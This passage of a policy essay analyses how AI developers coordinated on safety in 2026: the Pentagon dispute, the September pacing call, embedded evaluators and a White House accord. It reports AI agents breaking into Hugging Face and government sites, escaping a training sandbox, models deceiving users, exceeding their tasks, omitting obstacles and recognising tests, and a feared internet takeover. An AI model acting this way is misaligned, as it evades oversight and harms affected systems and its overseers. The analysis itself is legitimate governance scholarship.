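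OpenAI's decision fits the theory poorly. Amodei had published his refusal the day before OpenAI reached its agreement, so OpenAI knew where Anthropic stood. It may have been less sure about Google and xAI, and if either was going to accept, a refusal by OpenAI would have achieved little. Still, Anthropic's public commitment to a limit was not enough to get its closest competitor to hold to the same limit.

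### Taking the business or defending the limit

If OpenAI was simply taking business that Anthropic had forfeited, we would expect it to have moved quickly and accepted the department's terms. It negotiated while Anthropic was resisting, signed on the day of the ban and agreed to "all lawful purposes". In September, Michael said that about 90% of the department's classified work had left Anthropic's models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The work on Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting software, had moved months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and Grok.

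If OpenAI was instead defending a common limit through different contract terms, it should have pressed for that limit even when it had nothing to gain commercially. Its requests on behalf of Anthropic and other companies and the stronger surveillance clause it added after signing both fit this account. OpenAI also says it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, similarly thought OpenAI had been happy to leave the burden of that work to Anthropic.

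The order of events favours the commercial explanation. A company defending a common limit would have had the most influence before it signed, when the department still lacked a replacement for Claude. OpenAI could have made its signature conditional on equal terms for all developers, or on the withdrawal of the threat against Anthropic. It asked for both but signed without waiting for an answer.

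Michael's email of 4 March is the best evidence against a purely commercial reading. It shows that the department still wanted a contract with Anthropic after signing with OpenAI, and thought the two sides had nearly agreed on the wording. So OpenAI's deal did not by itself shut Anthropic out, and the terms the two companies would accept may have been closer than their public quarrel suggested. On balance, OpenAI took the business and defended a weaker version of the limit, while xAI is not known to have defended any version of it.

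### When the customer can go elsewhere

The hardest test of costly restraint is refusing a customer who can go to a rival. A company that delays a model can still sell it later, and some customers will wait. But if a company refuses a use that a rival will supply, it loses the contract to that rival and the use goes ahead anyway, so the company can't point to any harm it prevented. The rival can say that turning the contract down would have changed nothing. Every supplier can make the same excuse, so the limit protects the public only if all of them regard it as binding.

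Anthropic's conduct does well on this test. Its product was already in use, its limits had been in its contracts from the start, and Hegseth had told it the consequences of refusing. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and the government did not rebut this. The actual loss was smaller because Lin suspended the widest measures within a month. The formal designation was also narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. Much of the threatened loss came from government punishment rather than competition.

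On 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, partly because less careful rivals would carry on regardless. Two days later, it refused to give up its military limits, even though rivals might supply AI for the same uses. One possible explanation is that a pause is meant to reduce the overall danger, and a rival can undo that by carrying on. But a company that thinks mass surveillance is wrong has reason not to take part, whoever else does. This explains the surveillance limit better than the weapons limit, since Amodei was willing in principle to help build autonomous weapons once they were reliable.

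But Anthropic was keeping its own rule, not one developers had agreed on together. Neither the White House nor the Seoul pledges limited military use, so OpenAI broke no joint promise by signing with the Pentagon. Anthropic accepted a serious loss, and no competitor is known to have turned down the same business in support.

The department could not replace Anthropic everywhere. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model, which was unusually capable at cybersecurity. A developer with a clear lead can therefore keep a limit more easily, because the customer has no equally good alternative. Michael said in September that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and that its priority now was to have several. Having several will make the next company that refuses easier to replace.

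## The call to slow down in September 2026

No rival joined Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, and the heads of three competing developers publicly agreed within nine hours. Publicly agreeing is easy, so what each company promised and what it did over the next twelve weeks are better evidence.

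### What employees asked for in July

Developers had been discussing a slowdown since early summer. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. According to Fortune (2026), its condition was that several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms. OpenAI had taken a different position a day earlier. It wanted democratic governments to determine the rules, rather than companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

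In July, employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI does the work of AI researchers. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast model capabilities advance, without stopping development. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted to make slowing down possible, but did not yet ask anyone to do it.

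At one count, 1,171 people had signed, and *Pacing the Frontier* later listed 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. These four help decide what their companies build next, unlike most of the employees who had criticised xAI's missing safety report or the Pentagon's demands.

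John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Each company may privately want to slow down, but that is little use unless the companies know this about each other and know that the others know it too. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms for coordinating before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI was more pessimistic, writing that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

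### Nine hours on 12 September

Over the summer, AI agents from several developers got into outside computer systems during tests. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about the technology.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He also feared that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, and he thought every frontier developer, not only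 OpenAI, should act as if the attack had happened to it.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times of Amodei's essay and three responses. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". He had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Microsoft's chief executive also agreed, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed.

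These replies are the clearest sign so far that the developers recognise a common interest. Six months earlier, Amodei had accused Altman's company of lying about its safeguards. Now each publicly sided with the other, even though slowing down could cost both of them money.

The companies also had a political reason to endorse a slowdown. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that the endorsement may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Avoiding regulation would also be a common interest, but it gives a company no reason to keep its word once the threat has passed.

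### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, partly because of antitrust law.
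- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators, whether or not its rivals followed. It called on governments to require the same of those rivals. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

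Embedding evaluators was the least burdensome of the three steps, because an evaluator in the building doesn't delay a model. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This echoes the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its general promise to pause. Embedded evaluators also make the other two steps possible. If two companies agree to slow down and neither can see inside the other, each has to trust the other's word or assume that it is cheating.

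Amodei also had to explain why he wanted to slow down in 2026 when he had thought it made little sense in 2023. He argued that early models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from more time with them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thought even an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

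The table separates what the leaders endorsed from what their companies took on.

| Developer | Response on 12 September | Concrete act promised | Limit accepted on its own speed | Conduct by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei wrote the essay | Embedded evaluators, whatever rivals do | None in September; a 14-day wait from 30 November | Evaluators at work inside; next model delayed; general release of new frontier models on hold |
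| OpenAI | Altman agreed | Embedded evaluators | None; proposes shared limits without a figure | Training paused; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved; four outside assessors signed |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis endorsed the direction | None in his reply | None known | Planning a standards authority with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| xAI | Musk agreed | None in his reply | None known | No public step known |

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. ABC News reported that he also said the company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which goes further than OpenAI's position in June. In 2023 and 2024, the companies had signed texts that governments presented to them. This time, Anthropic made a promise and OpenAI matched it the same day. Neither promised the other anything, but Anthropic would have had good reason to complain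 if OpenAI did not keep its promise.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admitted that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

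On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from the non-profit evaluator METR had begun work with employee-like access. It was also working with another outside evaluator, SecureBio. The six members of the METR team can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. This is reasonable, since some details would help attackers or competitors. But readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing, so it matters a great deal whether METR may object to one publicly.

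Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet this standard. Accenture is a harder case because it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI and has a billion-dollar joint plan with the company it is assessing.

OpenAI's progress was slower and more troubled. On 9 October, less than a month after Altman's promise, it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting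 its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the messages are not public. A company may reasonably discipline people who pass on secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But embedded evaluation depends on employees speaking frankly to evaluators, and the three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Clear, published rules on what staff may tell evaluators would have protected OpenAI's secrets and its employees better than dismissals can.

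On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under an accord that AI companies had signed at the White House on 29 September, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz found this reading of the accord plausible, but took the silence about Altman's stronger promise as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

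OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still deliver what Altman promised. But so far the rule has shrunk, and no one has explained why. The complaint came from a commentator. Anthropic does not seem to have objected publicly, even though Altman had matched its promise on the day it was made.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before Apollo became one of OpenAI's assessors, lists three problems that could make embedded evaluation ineffective: too little access, too few resources, and findings that carry little weight in a company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This would especially help with the third problem, because a company that went ahead after an evaluator refuted its claim would be doing so knowingly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have given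 its evaluators the power to stop a launch.

### A training pause and a shelved model

OpenAI did more to slow itself down than its record on evaluators might suggest. In late September, it paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as the second halt in three months. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. It later linked the pause to an agent that had escaped a training sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

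The White House had not asked OpenAI to stop, and President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI was therefore not obeying the administration, but an embarrassed company has its own reasons to stop and look for the fault. The July halt also followed an incident. In both cases OpenAI was reacting to its own failures, and it might have done the same if it had no rivals.

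OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of costly restraint. The company had planned to release the model in October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

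OpenAI gave up a planned product's release date because of a safety standard, while Anthropic and Google could keep selling their own products. No developer made a comparable sacrifice in the earlier White House or Seoul episodes. However, the standard was OpenAI's own, and a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product that business customers might have rejected anyway.

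The delay was fairly short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes good scores harder to trust. OpenAI seems to have treated roughly matching the previous model's results as good enough for release. That standard can stop a model from getting worse, but pacing was meant to make safety improve as capabilities grow, and the standard doesn't require that.

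OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It described safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes during research to close monitoring of models its own staff use.

### Anthropic's speed limit

On 30 November, Anthropic became the first of these developers to quantify its own restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

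The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei wanted to distinguish ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, from a future in which models build their successors with no human involvement, and time is easier to measure than the share of research that a model has done.

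Anthropic adopted a 14-day version immediately. During those two weeks its staff may use a new frontier model for safety and security work, but not for research that would make future models more capable. Parekh lists the other steps:

- The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest.
- Dozens of technical staff had moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were moving.
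- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

The delay to pretraining is the most substantial of these. Amodei wrote that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no particular incident had prompted it (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He also pointed out that six weeks is a long delay when the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Unlike the pacing clauses in Anthropic's safety policy, the delay does not depend on what rivals do.

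The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back much less, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and go without only the new model's improvements for two weeks. The release pause also began at a convenient time, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier that month. Amodei called the steps experiments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise. Investors do not seem to have minded, since the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading.

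Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, in which case waiting 14 days for each would delay the catastrophe by 84 days. He compared Amodei to a driver who knows he is near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. His main complaint was that Anthropic wanted 60 to 90 days for everybody but would not adopt them alone. He believed that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

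His arithmetic leaves out whatever safety researchers learn during the wait, and the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require. But if the danger is as near as Amodei describes, a two-week wait is hard to defend as a response. It makes more sense as a test of whether a company can carry out such a rule, and Amodei called it a first small step.

Amodei also expects one company's restraint to influence the others through hiring. When job candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. This is the "race to the top" that Anthropic has hoped for since 2023, and Amodei compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. In Bull's terms, this is how a competitive system can produce good behaviour. A rival copies the practice to attract recruits and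 will drop it when recruits stop asking for it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raised a different problem. Amodei concedes that his method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals both to improve safety and to build more powerful AI. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains do not justify the acceleration.

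### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known attack on the September call came from David Sacks, a former Trump administration official. Late that Saturday, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture too, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

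The charge has some basis. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow tends to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Testing, auditing and evaluators are expensive, and Anthropic can afford them more easily than a new company can. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some competitors, including Cohere, also pushed back against the leading developers' calls for regulation.

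Amodei's proposals partly address the concern about regulatory capture. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a single weak federal law and protection from lawsuits. However, a company that reaches the frontier later could still be at a disadvantage if its established rivals have designed the tests.

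Sacks also set a condition that anyone can check. By December, Anthropic had delayed a model and OpenAI had shelved one, without a law requiring either decision. Those decisions reasonably answer the claim that the companies would do nothing until the government acted. The answer is weaker for Google DeepMind and xAI, whose leaders endorsed the same essay but have announced no comparable delay. Voluntary action also does not prove that the companies' motives are pure, since a modest sacrifice now could win them a favourable law later.

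Other critics object to who is making the decisions, whatever their motives. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that a handful of executives and officials are making these choices in private, without political accountability. She quotes Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and answers that nobody elected him to make that trade. She also cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards are in place. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both developers and national governments.

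The companies can reply that they, at least, can act immediately, and that Amodei and Altman have both asked for public rules. These are good reasons for the companies to act first, but not for leaving the pace to them permanently. Any society of developers would face this difficulty, because rivals could keep every promise they made to one another and still agree on a pace that most of the public would reject.

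### A common measure without a common limit

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". The companies' own documents rarely phrase a commitment as a rule for all rivals, as this one does.

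They also suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of ten means that predicting what comes next is, on average, as hard as picking among ten equally likely options. Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he urged rivals to adopt the measure and warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. Amodei credited OpenAI with the idea, though Anthropic has not said it will be bound by it.

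A shared measure would be useful because developers can't agree to slow down unless they can tell how fast they are going. Perplexity is a single number that is hard to dispute, provided everyone tests on the same unseen text. But later training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build something dangerous.

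The proposal also lacks the parts that would make it a rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had described pacing as requiring both collective action by developers and government intervention. Yet *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published nine days after Altman endorsed a slower pace, still listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals. OpenAI planned to use that researcher on alignment and to keep people involved, so the goal does not strictly contradict pacing, but building such a researcher is what Amodei most wanted to slow.

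Other developers leave these gaps too. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in early November and found many proposals but no clear rules. METR's work with Anthropic and OpenAI could become a shared practice, and so could the standards authority the two companies are planning with Google. For now, each developer sets its own pace and reports on it in its own way. If OpenAI starts training a much stronger model in January, Anthropic may think this is reckless, but OpenAI will not have broken any agreed limit.

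## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint safety text, at the White House. President Trump signed it too. The accord set no pace, although the heads of the first four companies had endorsed a slower one seventeen days earlier. Its name comes from Trump's order that day that federal agencies use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

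*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document has one page of text and one of signatures. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch that day. xAI's signature matters more than most because the company had signed neither the 2023 pledges nor the Forum's information-sharing agreement. Huang had rejected the call to slow down two weeks earlier, and signing this text did not require him to change his position.

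### The four layers

Under the accord, each company that trains or deploys frontier models is supposed to set up four layers of controls and audits. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) has the fullest account of the wording. In the summer of 2026, several AI agents got out of test environments and onto the open internet.

1. Internal controls should notice this and stop it. They monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and cover hacking as well as biological and chemical threats.
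2. An internal team, which the company must "empower", checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the fault that let the agent out.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and has to make sure that the company fixes what they found.

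*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the signatories already followed several of the accord's practices and that the leading developers had internal guardrails, though these didn't always work. For example, the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. OpenAI's safety framework also gave a board committee some oversight before the accord.

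The fourth layer, a committee that hears directly from safety staff, is probably the most useful. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee would let staff raise such warnings without going through executives. Large companies handle financial risk in much the same way, with outside auditors who report to independent directors.

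The accord's audits also have a weakness that financial audits avoid, because the company sets the standard it is judged by. An accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are meant to do, so a weak monitor would pass if it worked as designed.

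The companies promised to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors better criteria to check against. They could build on a framework for AI safety audits that AIUC, a startup, published in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies.

### What the accord leaves out

The reported terms set no deadline for any of the four layers and no limit on how fast a company may advance. They do not define a frontier model, an independent auditor or a robust control, and they name nobody to hear complaints. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of repercussions for companies that fall short, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

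The accord is weaker than earlier pledges in two respects. The 2023 signatories promised to report publicly on each significant new model, and the Seoul signatories promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. The 2026 signatories promised to fix the problems they find, but they did not promise to hold a model back until they have done so.

The missing definitions soon mattered. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about one researcher's communication with METR. This raised a fair question about whether internal checkers are "empowered" if they can lose their jobs that way. OpenAI might have a good answer, but the accord makes nobody responsible for asking. It is similarly unclear whether Accenture counts as "independent", given its joint investment plan with Anthropic.

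The accord sets no limit on the pace of AI development, which probably reflects Trump's wishes more than the companies'. Amodei and Altman had just called for a slower pace, whereas Trump promised on the day of the signing not to "stifle" the technology. A text that all seven signatories could accept had to leave pace out. The developers could still have agreed on a limit among themselves, without Trump. The only obstacle was the legal risk that competitors run when they agree to hold back products.

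### Obligation without enforcement

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". According to *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026), Newsweek's scornful commentary argued that AI cannot conceive of morality and that morality is perhaps the last word anyone would associate with American boardrooms. The first objection is misplaced because the companies made the promise and nobody is relying on the models to keep it. The second may be true, but Bull would not have thought it settled the matter.

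Bull counted moral rules and established customs, as well as law, among the rules of international society. States enforce all of them by protesting, retaliating or refusing to cooperate. So an accord without a penalty clause can still bind its signatories in Bull's sense, provided they would treat a breach as a wrong that the offender must answer for.

The accord's lack of an interpreter is a more serious defect than its lack of a penalty. Bull thought that rules affect conduct only if somebody makes, enforces and interprets them, and adapts them to new circumstances. States often manage without a judge because their diplomats argue over what treaties mean, and the treaties are specific enough to make this possible. A developer that wanted to accuse a rival of having insufficiently "robust" controls would find very little in the accord to support the charge.

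Trump's comparison of the accord to a constitution is therefore poor, because constitutions set up offices and determine who decides disputes. The accord is closer to six parallel pledges with an agreement to keep talking.

### Whom the signatories answer to

The accord is written mostly for the public. The signatories declared each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and said it should earn the trust of its customers and the public. Zuckerberg likewise said the purpose was to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. But the public can't check whether it is, because the companies don't have to publish what their auditors find.

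The same declaration nearly rules out duties between rivals. If each company answers for its own technology, Meta has no standing to ask what Google's auditor discovered. The promise to meet regularly is the exception, since no company can keep it alone. It could bring xAI, which never joined the Forum, into continuing talks on standards with competitors that did. It also overlaps with the standards authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning by themselves, and the accord does not settle how the two would fit together.

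Trump signed the accord, but its reported terms give him no duties or rights. His influence comes from outside the text. His administration had blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over contract terms, so a company that embarrassed him over the accord would have reason to worry. That gives the accord some force, but a company that complies because it fears the president has not accepted a duty to its competitors.

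### "A start" or "accepting responsibility"

Amodei politely stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes him as saying that by working with the president "we can win safely". David Sacks, who had called the September proposals a possible bid for regulatory capture, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean Sacks considered the job done.

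Both Amodei and Sacks can use the accord's text to support their positions. The signatories wrote that it might one day "make sense to codify these steps", and that they would carry them out whether or not anyone required it. Sacks can rely on the second statement. Amodei built on the first statement two months later, when he proposed legislation with mandatory testing and a speed limit.

Sacks's reading has some merit. A company that has publicly accepted responsibility finds it harder to argue later that safety was the government's job, an excuse that developers have sometimes come close to using. But accepting responsibility usually means that somebody can hold you to it, and in September nobody could hold the companies to theirs. Amodei's description fits the document better, because it couldn't accomplish much until somebody added dates and standards.

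### The bill that Cruz blocked

On the day of the signing, the Senate had a chance to add some of them by law. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, so a single objection was enough to stop it, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, blocking the bill that day without a Senate vote.

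Under the bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. The accord has no equivalent of the early access or the incident reports, and it leaves standards to the companies.

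Cruz said that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

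The accord does not seem to have caused the bill's defeat. Warner made his request before the White House released the text, and Roll Call's account of Cruz's reasons does not include the accord. It may have had more effect in the House of Representatives. After the White House meeting, Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock-market listings in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. Anthropic's leaked prospectus had just described how the company could reach a valuation above $2 trillion. Altman partly answered Schatz by saying that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from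 private investors in the meantime.

The coming election gave the companies a reason to sign the accord, as it had given them a reason to endorse a slowdown. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress.

### Deadlines in December

Trump had said he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and would soon name an "AI czar". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All three hold government office, so developers are unlikely to bring complaints about one another to the Force.

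The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies in early December. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). These dates fill the most obvious gap in the September text, but their order is awkward because the auditors are due before the standards.

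Anthropic's evaluators were at work by mid-October, and OpenAI presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling the accord. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not appear to have publicly named auditors by the first week of December. There is also no clear public record that any signatory formed a new board committee because of the accord, or that the six companies met without officials to work on standards.

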